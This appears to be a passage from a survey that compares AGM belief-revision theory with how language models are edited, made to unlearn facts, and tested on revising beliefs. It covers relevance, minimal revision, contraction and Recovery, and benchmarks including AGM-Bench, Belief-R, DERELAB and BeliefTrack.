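In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed a remedy that divides the basic sentences of the language into groups. All of K must follow from separate sets of beliefs, each using basic sentences from only one group. Every belief set has exactly one finest division of this kind. Parikh's relevance condition requires that if the new sentence uses basic sentences from only one group, beliefs expressed in those of other groups survive. The condition is compatible with the AGM postulates. In the two-weight memory, each fact forms its own group, so the condition rules out (−2, 0) and permits (−2, 1.5).

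The condition rules out too much in the case of Arthur Green. The agent believes that Green studied at the architecture school (p) and that if he did, he is an architect (p→q). These beliefs generate the same belief set as Cn({p, q}), so p and q fall into different groups. If the agent then learns that Green is not an architect, the agent must keep believing that he studied at the school and give up the rule about its graduates. The agent cannot conclude that he never studied there, even if the agent trusts the rule more than the record of his education. Once p and q are both in K, the division does not reflect the link between them, so the condition protects clearly connected beliefs as well as unconnected ones.

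Like Dalal's ranking of worlds, the condition depends on which sentences count as basic. Suppose we describe the two-weight memory with the basic sentences "the first fact is true" and "the two facts are both true or both false". When the agent learns that the first fact is false, it must now keep the other sentence, so it has to conclude that the second fact is false too, and the condition favours (−2, 0). For a language model, an observer would again have to choose the basic sentences.

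### When minimal change prevents learning

AGM theory mainly deals with whether beliefs are consistent, while learning theory studies whether a method of revising beliefs eventually leads to the truth. Aravanis describes results that connect the two. Kevin Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can greatly restrict what an agent can learn, and can cause what he called "inductive amnesia". Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets compared conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision. Minimal revision moves only the most plausible worlds compatible with the new information to the front. Under suitable assumptions, an agent using conditioning or lexicographic revision can learn whatever is learnable from the evidence, but an agent using minimal revision cannot always do so.

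A small version of Green's case shows how it fails. The agent knows that at least one of p and q is true. It receives only true reports of p and of q, repeated indefinitely, and never a report that either is false. If only p is true, the agent will receive reports of p alone, so to reach the right conclusion it must consider "only p" more plausible than "both". By the same reasoning, it must consider "only q" more plausible than "both".

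Now suppose that p and q are both true. A lexicographic agent starts with the order "only p", "only q", "both". After each report, it moves all the worlds compatible with that report to the front.

| Report | Minimal revision believes | Lexicographic revision believes |
|---|---|---|
| p | Only p | Only p |
| q | Only q | Both |
| p again | Only p | Both |
| q again | Only q | Both |

Under minimal revision, each report makes the agent discard what it learned from the previous one, for as long as the reports continue. Every step satisfies the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's conditions. No other starting order helps, because any order that allows the agent to learn "only p" and "only q" ranks both ahead of the truth.

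The failure depends on the kind of evidence. Aravanis cites a later result by Baccini and colleagues that minimal revision can learn whatever is learnable in finite settings where negations can also be observed. In this example, if the agent starts with all three worlds equally plausible and also receives true reports when p is false and when q is false, minimal revision leads it to the truth in every case.

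When an editor alternates between the two facts in the two-weight memory, the weights gradually come to fit both. Setting the first answer to −1 with the smallest possible weight change lowers the second to −0.2. Restoring the second to 1 in the same way moves the first to −0.28, and correcting the first again leaves the second at 0.57. Each round undoes less of the previous one, and the weights approach (−1, 2), where both answers are correct. Each step is minimal, as in minimal revision, but the weights retain part of the effect of earlier steps. This process takes many repetitions, whereas a model editor usually presents each fact once, which is why the more durable editing methods keep a record of earlier keys.

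## Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite

The model edits described so far replace one answer with another. In contraction, an agent that gives up "Arthur Green is an architect" should end up with no view on whether he is one, so there is no new answer to train a model towards. Contraction is the first step of revision under the Levi identity, but it is hard to carry out on its own in a language model.

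### A model always outputs something

After contraction, K contains neither the abandoned belief nor its negation, but a language model's probabilities for the next token must still add up to 1. Suppose that after "Arthur Green works as an" the model gives "architect" a probability of 0.7, "engineer" 0.1, and thousands of other words the rest. If an editor reduces "architect" to zero and the other words keep their proportions, "engineer" rises to 0.33. If a belief requires a probability above 0.5, the model now counts as having no belief about Green's job. But it will still write "engineer" a third of the time, and a user can't tell that reply from one that expresses a belief.

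Spreading the probability evenly would not help, because an agent with no view about Green still believes that there are more teachers than astronauts. Suspending judgement therefore has to be a response that the model has learned, such as "I don't know", and it must have learned to give it about Green without giving it about everyone else. The reply is also a claim about the model, which is misleading if the weights still favour "architect". (The "neither" class of the three-way truth probes may not capture suspended judgement either.)

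### Recovery

AGM theory also restricts how much a contraction may remove. The Recovery postulate is

K ⊆ (K÷p) + p

If an agent gives up p and then adds it back, everything it used to believe returns. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) traces the idea to Gärdenfors, who in 1982 considered it a reasonable requirement. It often seems right. For example, someone who loses and then regains the belief that they have a dollar in their pocket ends up with the same beliefs as before.

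The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing even that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter.

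The cause is the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". It follows from "she had a son", so it was in K, and Recovery requires the contraction to keep it, just as q→p survived every contraction in Green's case. Yet the reader's only reason to accept the conditional was the novel. In a second example, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal, under Recovery they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

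Logicians can't just delete Recovery, because something has to prevent needless losses. For belief sets, the seemingly milder postulate of core-retainment entails Recovery. It lets an agent drop a belief only if that belief helps some part of K to imply p. Severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but makes the agent give up unrelated beliefs together, and the encyclopedia describes the search for a plausible alternative as an open problem. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) finds Recovery natural under its own interpretation of contraction. It finds Recovery open to question if contraction is an actual change of belief in response to some input, and removing a fact from a model's weights is an actual change.

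To test Recovery in a model, a researcher would remove a fact, teach it again and check whether everything lost with it had returned. The two-weight memory from the discussion of minimal change passes this test. Its weights are (1, 0.5), its two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both answers are 1. The smallest change that brings the first answer to a neutral 0 is (−1, 0), which also lowers the second answer to 0.4. The smallest change that then restores the first answer is (1, 0), which also returns the second to 1.

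But this memory can also bring back a fact that nobody has retaught. Suppose an editor leaves the first answer at 0 and restores only the second. The smallest sufficient change moves the weights to (0.36, 0.98), which raises the first answer to 0.36, a weak "yes". An answer of exactly 0 is easily disturbed, so a lasting suspension of judgement would require counting a range of answers as neutral.

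Whether Recovery is desirable depends on why the belief was removed. After a mistaken deletion, an operator would want everything back. But a model that was never trained on the novel would have no reason to conclude that Cleopatra had a son just because it learned that she had a child. Anyone who wants a model to behave as if it had never processed the novel should therefore want Recovery to fail.

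### What unlearning aims at

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. One motive is that privacy laws such as the EU's let people request the deletion of their personal data (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*). Developers divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most methods train the existing model towards a substitute target. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out when each substitute gives the same result as retraining.

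| Target | What the model should do when asked about Green's job | When this matches retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Raised loss | Give "architect" a low probability | The retrained model would also find "architect" improbable |
| Uniform output | Give every candidate answer the same probability | The retrained model would have no preference |
| Refusal | Reply "I don't know" or decline to answer | The retrained model would also favour that reply |

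Raising the loss on the forget set reverses ordinary training, so the model predicts that data worse. This makes "architect" an improbable answer for Green's occupation but doesn't control what replaces it. The editor must also decide how many answers to suppress, because the model may still write that Green designs buildings if there are too few, and it loses answers that the retained data support if there are too many. Training the model to refuse changes what it writes about Green but may change nothing else. A uniform target, which gives every occupation the same probability, looks most like a gap in the belief set K, but it also discards the belief that teachers outnumber astronauts.

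Matching a retrained model is closer to deleting an entry from a belief base, because it removes a source and leaves what the others support. Suppose a model gives "architect" a probability of 0.9, but would give it 0.6 if retrained without one document, because other documents also mention Green's job. A method that pushes the probability down to 0.05 falls 0.55 below the retrained model's. Cong and colleagues prove that suppression always causes at least this much error when the retained data support the suppressed answers.

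However, the retrained model still favours "architect", whereas contracting K by "Green is an architect" must remove that sentence from K. The right result depends on the request. A publisher who withdraws a book wants to remove the book's influence, while Green, asking for privacy, may want the information about his profession removed, whatever its source. Only Green's request is for AGM contraction.

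Cong and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the data to be forgotten contributes to each possible next token and subtracts that amount from the model's output scores. It also adds back an estimate of the support from similar retained data. The method had the best overall score in five of six main settings on a benchmark about fictitious authors. But it corrects the scores while the model generates text, so the original weights still hold the forgotten material.

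### Facts that imply the removed one

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines deep unlearning for facts linked by logical rules. This is the definition closest to AGM contraction. In the paper's example, a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it retains that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. Unlearning is deep only if the target does not follow from the retained facts, and it is minimal if restoring any part of what was removed would make the target follow again. These requirements correspond to Success and minimal change, applied to a finite base.

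As in AGM theory, there can be several minimal sets of facts to remove. Here, one can remove either the fact about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts in their dataset. In AGM theory, entrenchment would determine the choice among them, but Wu and colleagues score a method on whichever set it came closest to removing.

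Researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, then tried to remove one relationship at a time. Gradient ascent, the simplest way of raising the loss, could remove the target itself with little damage to other facts. Removing at least 80 per cent of a minimal set was much harder. At that level, even the best combination of method and model kept on average only 77 per cent of the facts that should have stayed. The models retained other family relationships less well than people's birthplaces and jobs.

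Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on larger models and facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer produces the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still store the fact that they have the same parents, which implies it. The researchers searched each model for arguments of this kind. They then removed the target fact alone, the target with every supporting fact they had found, or the target with a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose removal breaks every argument.

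The table shows the results of gradient ascent on 100 targets. The first score for each model is 0 if the supporting arguments are as strong as before and 1 if all of them have failed. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B: arguments broken | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: arguments broken | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
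|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Target and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Removing all the support made Gemma lose all its old answers about nearby facts and score zero on a reasoning test, though its general knowledge barely declined. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left more of the arguments intact.

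This procedure resembles kernel contraction of a belief base, with confidence in place of entrenchment, but it adds confidence values together. That requires numbers, and an entrenchment ordering gives only a ranking. Suppose two arguments share a fact with confidence 0.9, and each also uses a fact of its own with confidence 0.5. The minimum cut removes the shared fact, because 0.9 is less than 0.5 + 0.5. An agent who gave up the least entrenched sentence in each argument would keep the shared fact and drop the other two.

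The scoring also doesn't distinguish giving up a belief from replacing it. An argument counts as broken if the model gets one of its facts wrong, so a model passes whether it now names a different father for Ron or chooses "Unknown". *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) makes a similar choice when it checks whether a model still knows facts it was meant to keep. Its judging model is instructed to answer "NO" whether the tested model forgets a fact, refuses to answer or contradicts it. In AGM terms, forgetting a fact leaves the agent with no view on it, contradicting it means believing its negation, and refusing to answer is not a belief state.

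### Collateral loss and returning facts

Unlearning can damage other knowledge, but losing what the model knew only from the forget set is not a fault, because a model retrained without that set would not know it either. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts as collateral only the damage that retraining would have avoided, and finds that this damage is localized in two simple kinds of model. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found that the damage in language models weakened with distance in meaning from the forgotten material but extended beyond its subject. Features of the data helped predict the damage before unlearning.

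The results of unlearning also depend on the model's earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied unlearning to versions of Llama 3.2 3B with different sequences of earlier training. In four of six sequences, only the targeted response became less likely. In the other two, a response with a similar meaning also became less likely. Differences in entrenchment could explain why the same request has different effects, but not why unlearning affects one wording of a belief without affecting an equivalent one.

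A model may retain knowledge even after it stops giving the targeted answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods suppress a model's outputs while its internal activations still carry the information. Further training can then restore that information, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the new training data seem unrelated to the forgotten material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reserves the term "genuine unlearning" for irreversible erasure that leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

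However, a returning answer does not prove that the model had kept the fact. If the two-weight memory starts from zero and learns only its second fact, its weights become (0.6, 0.8), and it answers the first question with 0.6 although it never learned the first fact. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where some tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect, and concluded that evaluations can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. A fairer test gives the same further training to a model that was never trained on the forgotten data and compares the two models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are numerical representations of linked facts.

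A fact can sometimes be removed cleanly even when it shares storage with others. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that stores several facts by adding their codes into one list of numbers. Because the encoding is known, a program can recompute the code for one fact and subtract it. In a test with five facts, accuracy on the erased fact fell from 82.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1 per cent. Adding the same code back would restore the original list exactly. Nobody has a comparable code for each fact in a language model's weights.

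### Withdrawing a reason in the prompt

A user who withdraws a statement during a conversation is also asking for contraction, but the withdrawal only adds text to the prompt. Critics have raised a related objection to AGM contraction, which requires K÷p, the belief set that remains after giving up p, to be a subset of the original set K. People usually stop believing something because they have learned something new, and that new information arguably belongs in the resulting set.

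Park and colleagues tested how ten open-weight models respond when a user withdraws one of the reasons for a conclusion. In their simplest task, a model should choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has priority and the model correctly picks A. The user then withdraws the statement "A has priority" and asks again. The answer should still be A if the scores are 9 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, but it should change to B if A has 7 and B has 9.

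In the other tasks, models must work out where someone is from a series of reports about their movements (bAbI), or whether a statement follows from given premises (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent when they answer at once and when they write a short explanation first.

| Task | First answer | Should stay: at once | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: at once | Should change: with reasoning |
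|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The selection task is the clearest example, because the models got almost every first answer right. A model that ruled out the candidate whose priority was withdrawn, then picked the better of the other two, would score 0 when the answer should stay the same and 100 when it should change. OLMo 3 7B scored 0.2 and 98.9. High accuracy on changed answers therefore doesn't show that a model has reconsidered the remaining facts.

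Individual models differ widely from these averages. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3 32B was right 97.8 per cent of the time without written reasoning, and Qwen3 14B only 17.1 per cent. Written reasoning raised Qwen3 14B to 97.5 per cent, but raised Mistral 7B only from 5.4 to 9.0 per cent. The models tested have between 4 and 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

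The models wrongly gave up the conclusion when they lost one reason for it. When A has the highest score, A wins if it has priority and also wins if nobody does. Even a model that mistook the withdrawal for a denial of A's priority should therefore keep its answer. In AGM terms, the rule and the scores are still in the belief set K and still support A, so Closure keeps the conclusion in K. A truth maintenance system would likewise keep the conclusion until every justification for it was gone.

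Some of the written explanations show this error directly. In one case, two Gemma models named candidate X, with 774 points, as the highest scorer, although the candidate who had lost priority had 837. Qwen3 32B made a different error in a ProofWriter example. It wrote that a statement could no longer be derived, which made "Unknown" the right answer, but it answered "False", replacing the belief with its negation when it should only have given the belief up. Park and colleagues chose these cases because many models failed them, so the cases don't indicate how common each error is.

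Telling the five tested models to judge from the remaining evidence raised their accuracy only a little, by 8.6 percentage points on the selection task when the answer should stay the same, and by 3.2 points on average across the four tasks.

The researchers also tested whether a model's own first answer was misleading it. They blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, between the last token of the prompt and parts of the conversation. On selection-task items where the answer should stay the same, blocking the first answer raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3. The first answer doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error. Blocking both lowered accuracy by 39.3 points on bAbI but only 0.2 on FOLIO. This evidence is weak because information could still reach the last token through other parts of the prompt, and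 the compared runs started from separately generated first answers.

Training on the correct answers worked much better. For the same five models, average accuracy when the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent on the selection task. Training also made the models better at suspending judgement. On ProofWriter, where the right answer after a change is always "Unknown", accuracy in those cases rose by 33.7 points.

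The gains on other tasks were much smaller. Models trained only on the selection task improved by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI when the answer should stay the same. They may have learned mostly the patterns of the selection task, since a general method for checking which reasons remain should have helped more on the other three.

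## Revising beliefs written out in the prompt

An edited language model might fail to adjust a related belief because it stores different facts in the same weights, or because it reasons badly about what follows from them. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by writing every relevant premise into the prompt. The belief base is then a known list of sentences, and a program can calculate what follows from it before and after each change.

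### What explicit premises control for

Suppose a prompt states that Arthur Green studied at the architecture school and that everyone who studied there is an architect, and then adds that Green is not an architect. If the model affirms all three sentences, the way its weights store facts about Green doesn't explain the failure, because the model didn't need to recall any. So if such failures are common, distributed storage is not the only obstacle to AGM revision. But a model that perfectly revises beliefs stated in a prompt may still be unable to revise its parametric knowledge, which is not written out.

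Parametric knowledge can also affect the answers. A model that is told in the prompt that penguins are birds and that birds normally fly may still deny that penguins fly, because it learned otherwise in training. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) prevents this by using invented words, such as "kitylu" and "deraw", that no model has learned anything about.

Even when beliefs are written out in the prompt, the model turns each sentence into activations, and in a transformer later text cannot alter the activations at earlier positions. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied the effects of this in eight models that had to turn a user's requests into database queries. After the user replaced one value with another, a probe could still read the old value where the user had first mentioned it, with 87 to 90 per cent accuracy (chance is 50). Blocking access to a mention reduced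 the model's preference for the mentioned value by an average of 14.7 units of log-probability if the value was current and 6.3 if the user had since replaced it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

When beliefs are written out in the prompt, revision tests avoid the problem of facts stored on top of one another in the weights, but the model must still keep an outdated premise from influencing its answer.

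### Testing a closed set with a finite number of questions

AGM's postulates describe infinite belief sets, and a researcher can ask only finitely many questions, but one counterexample is enough to refute a postulate. The prompt in the table already includes the statements that Green studied at the school and that its graduates are architects.

| Postulate | New sentence | Answers that violate it |
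|---|---|---|
| Success | Green is not an architect | The model does not affirm the new sentence. |
| Consistency | Green is not an architect | It affirms the new sentence and both old ones. |
| Closure | Green lives in Atlanta | It affirms both old sentences but not that Green is an architect. |
| Inclusion | Green lives in Atlanta | It affirms that Green owns a house. |
| Vacuity | Green lives in Atlanta | It no longer affirms that Green studied at the school. |
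| Extensionality | "Green is not an architect" in one chat, "It is false that Green is an architect" in another | It answers later questions differently in the two chats. |

Showing that a model satisfies a postulate is harder than showing that it violates one. If a model violates a postulate on 1 per cent of the relevant questions, a random sample of 100 questions will miss every violation 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A test can also miss a violation of Consistency if it asks about only two of three sentences that are jointly inconsistent.

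Asking a model about every statement is possible only for tiny languages. A language with five basic sentences has 32 possible worlds and 2³², or about four billion, statements that differ in meaning. A researcher could instead ask whether the model rules out each of the 32 worlds. Those answers determine a belief set only if the model's beliefs are closed under logic and unaffected by wording, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

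When new information contradicts existing beliefs, as when a model is told that Green is not an architect, the AGM postulates permit several revisions. A benchmark that accepts only one of them tests more than AGM theory. It must either specify which beliefs to prefer or word the new information so that it identifies the mistaken premise.

### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench* (2026) is the most direct test of the theory so far. It used 2,400 synthetic scenarios to check whether seven models satisfied six postulates (Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation) and Darwiche and Pearl's conditions on repeated revision. All the models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

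What these violations mean depends on how Inclusion is defined. The benchmark glosses it as "minimal change", which rules out both dropping beliefs needlessly and adding unsupported ones, but the formal postulate only limits what an agent may add, as the *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains. If a model is told that Green lives in Atlanta and drops its belief about his profession, it has changed more than it needed to but has not violated Inclusion. It would violate Inclusion by adding the belief that he owns a house, even if it dropped nothing. When the new sentence contradicts K, no answer can violate Inclusion, because the two together imply everything.

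*Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes that Preservation is another name for Vacuity, one of the six basic postulates. AGM-Bench lists the two separately and describes Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs, which sounds more like Parikh's relevance condition, an addition to AGM theory. Losing an unrelated belief violates Vacuity if the new sentence is compatible with K, but the postulates permit the loss if the new sentence contradicts K, because they allow full-meet revision. Some of the failures AGM-Bench counts may therefore be consistent with AGM, although any user would regard them as failures.

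Closure is missing from the list, and language models seem less likely to satisfy it than any other postulate. *LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026) qualifies the good results for Consistency. It tested 14 leading models on whether sets of propositions could be true together. On the hardest task, which required enumerating answers, the best model got only 34 per cent exactly right. Avoiding contradictions in a few answers is evidently easier than working out which combinations of answers are consistent.

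AGM-Bench found two kinds of error when models revised their beliefs repeatedly. Models kept retracted information, which the benchmark calls belief inertia, and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect, which it calls collateral damage. Inertia is easy to test using one of Darwiche and Pearl's conditions, under which revising by a sentence does not change the order of the worlds where that sentence is false. An agent that learns "Green works in Rome" and then "Green does not work in Rome" should therefore end up with the same beliefs as one that received only the second message. If a model still affirms that Green commutes through Rome, and would not have done so without the first message, it has kept a belief it should have given up. The test compares two conversations, so it does not require knowing the model's plausibility ordering.

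Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, revised better than ordinary chat models the first time but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. If mistakes were independent, the model that was better at a single revision would also hold up better over several. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each revision right would get five in a row right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model with an 85 per cent chance. Something about a longer history must therefore cause extra trouble for the reasoning models, although their faster decline need not leave them worse than the chat models in the end. The two reasoning models named in AGM-Bench, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both date from January 2025.

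### Belief-R and the two meanings of "if"

An earlier dataset, Belief-R, shows how much a score can depend on the way the test's designers read a sentence. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, based it on the suppression task, a psychology experiment from 1989. A model first receives two premises. In one example, they are that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then receives one of two further premises:

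- One is that she will study late there if the library stays open. Most people now withdraw the conclusion, because the library might be closed.
- The other is that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read. Most people keep the conclusion, because textbooks are just another reason to study.

The researchers tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger models handled the first two premises well, but their average accuracy across the two kinds of follow-up was at most about 50 per cent, which is what a model would score by always keeping its conclusion or always withdrawing it. Models that were good at withdrawing conclusions tended to be bad at keeping them, and vice versa. Many of the smaller models almost never withdrew a conclusion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

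A perfect AGM agent would also score 50 per cent. In classical logic, "if the library stays open then she will study late" is consistent with the earlier premises, and everything that followed from them still follows after it is added. The vacuity postulate therefore requires the agent to add it and keep the conclusion, and the task is to say what must follow if the premises are true. Yet that answer is wrong according to the dataset. The dataset's correct answers come from annotators, at least four out of five of whom had to agree, and the researchers discarded about a third of the original questions.

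The annotators' reading is still the sensible one, because a speaker who mentions the library's opening hours usually means that the student can't study there if it is closed. The new information therefore replaces the rule "if she has an essay, she will study late" with "if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late". AGM theory can handle that change, but only after someone has recognized it, much as an agent must first recognize that red lights undermine its reason for believing that an object is red. Belief-R thus tests both interpretation and revision, and the trade-off suggests that most models of the time could not reliably tell the two kinds of conditional apart.

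*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) avoids much of this ambiguity by stating the changes outright. Each turn of the conversation adds or removes facts and rules, and the model must then reassess its conclusion. Models were still often logically inconsistent, so misreading a speaker's intention cannot explain all the errors.

### Resisting evidence and overreacting to it

DERELAB also verifies the right answer at every turn of a conversation, and it can generate new problems as models improve. Its problems involve rules with exceptions. For example, a conversation might state that kitylus are normally deraw, then that Atool is a kitylu, and later that Atool is an exception. Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 conversations with 18,390 questions and tested nine models.

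Nearly all the models were more accurate after updates that supported their current answer than after updates that defeated it. The researchers call this gap in accuracy confirmation bias. However, a model that always repeats "yes" gets every supporting update right and every defeating one wrong, so it has the largest possible gap without weighing any evidence. A more revealing result is that several models correctly classified an update as weakening the conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion, so they failed to apply a premise they had interpreted correctly.

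The DERELAB result is compatible with the high rates of Success in AGM-Bench, because Success requires the model to accept the new sentence, whereas DERELAB tests a conclusion that the new sentence should overturn. The result is harder to reconcile with the support-withdrawal study, in which models abandoned justified answers more often than they kept unjustified ones. The models may be responding to the form of the message. "Withdraw this statement" seems to prompt a change of answer, while a plain statement of fact may not, and neither response requires the model to work out again which conclusions follow.

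GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, correctly judged whether a conclusion followed in 64 per cent of the easy questions about rules with exceptions and 55 per cent of the hard ones. The much smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 87 and 79 per cent. On problems about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1 scored between 71 and 97 per cent. Larger or generally more capable models are evidently not always better at this kind of revision.

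### BeliefTrack

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built BeliefTrack, a benchmark that is close to the possible-worlds version of AGM theory. A model receives a short list of hypotheses and must report after each piece of evidence which ones remain possible. The full list corresponds to the set of possible worlds, and the hypotheses still possible correspond to [K], so a program can compare the model's whole belief state with the correct one.

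In one task, the hypotheses are rules about triples of numbers. In this small example, the rule may be that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, or that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

| Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| None yet | Ascending; sum; difference |
| (3, 8, 1) does not fit the rule | Ascending; difference |
| (4, 5, 6) fits | Ascending; difference |
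| (−1, 7, 8) fits | Ascending |
| Correction: (3, 8, 1) does fit | Sum |

The triple (4, 5, 6) gives the model no reason to change its answer, and Xu and colleagues call changing it anyway a Failed Stay. The correction eliminates the only remaining rule and restores one that the model had excluded. A model that misses this makes a Failed Update. In a Failed Isolation, an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority, leads a model to abandon a correct answer. In the other task, the model must identify which faults in an electrical circuit fit a series of instrument readings.

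In a pilot test of 135 examples with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20 per cent for GPT-5.2, 32 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus. In the main experiments, the researchers used two smaller models. They first tried a prompt that explained how to keep track of the evidence, and then reinforcement learning. During training, the model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the weights change to make the better answers more likely. The score is the number of hypotheses that the answer shares with the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. If only "ascending" is correct, an answer of "ascending" and "difference" scores one half.

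The table gives failure rates in per cent for the newer model, Qwen3.5 9B.

| Task and failure | Untrained | With the prompt | Trained on this task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rules: update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rules: isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits: stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuits: update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
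| Circuits: isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 34.9 |

These rates reflect a strict standard, because an item counts as failed if any of three attempts fails. If the attempts are independent, a 19 per cent chance of failure on each produces a failure rate of 47 per cent. Across both models, training cut failures by 70.9 per cent on average, with a reduction of about 87 per cent on the task used for training and about 55 per cent on the other task. Training also made the models better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training examples contained none. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

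Xu and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without changing the weights. They collected cases in which the trained model succeeded and the untrained one failed, averaged the difference between the two models' activations at one layer, and added that average to the untrained model's activations on new problems. This steering reduced failures by 46.1 per cent on average, but by about 73 per cent for the rules and 19 per cent for the circuits.

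BeliefTrack does not test how a model chooses which beliefs to give up, the part of revision for which AGM theory needs an entrenchment ordering. Each correction identifies and replaces the faulty piece of evidence, so the model only has to recalculate what fits the corrected list, as a truth maintenance system would. The benchmark also specifies in advance what counts as evidence, whereas in ordinary conversation a remark from an authority may be a good reason to change one's mind. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could stop responding to legitimate corrections.

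### A missing mechanism or a trainable skill

Hase and colleagues, writing about edits to weights, doubted that language models have any learned mechanism for updating beliefs. The prompt experiments could support a similar conclusion. Models keep some conclusions that have lost their support and drop others that still have it. Instructions to reconsider help little and sometimes make the results worse. If a model had a general procedure for revision but failed to apply it, a clear reminder should help more than this.

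The alternative is that revision is a skill that ordinary training seldom rewards. BeliefTrack supports this view, because the rules and faults in the test set did not appear in training, so the models had not memorized answers, and the improvement carried over from number patterns to circuits. The steering result also suggests this, since an average over many problems cannot contain the answer to a new one, and every later layer of the steered model was unchanged. At least for the rules task, the untrained model must already have had much of what it needed to check hypotheses against evidence. It sometimes ranked a correct hypothesis first and then left it out of its answer, which also suggests that it was failing to use information it had.

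It remains uncertain how general the skill is. In both of BeliefTrack's tasks, a model lists the candidates that fit the evidence, and this shared format may make transfer between them unusually easy. In the support-withdrawal study, training on one task improved performance on the others by only a few percentage points. The two studies also used different training methods, so the difference in transfer could come from the methods, the tasks or both.

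Training can improve one part of the skill and worsen another. In *StateWise* (2026), models had to follow a user's instructions about how to reply as the user added some and withdrew others. One model learned to write out the exact list of current and withdrawn instructions in 92 per cent of turns on familiar kinds of conversation. But on new kinds, it went back to obeying withdrawn instructions 24.6 per cent of the time, up from 13.0 per cent before training. The training examples contained no such relapses, but nothing in the training penalized them either. Learning to write an accurate list of beliefs, which is what AGM theory describes, did not ensure that the model acted on it.

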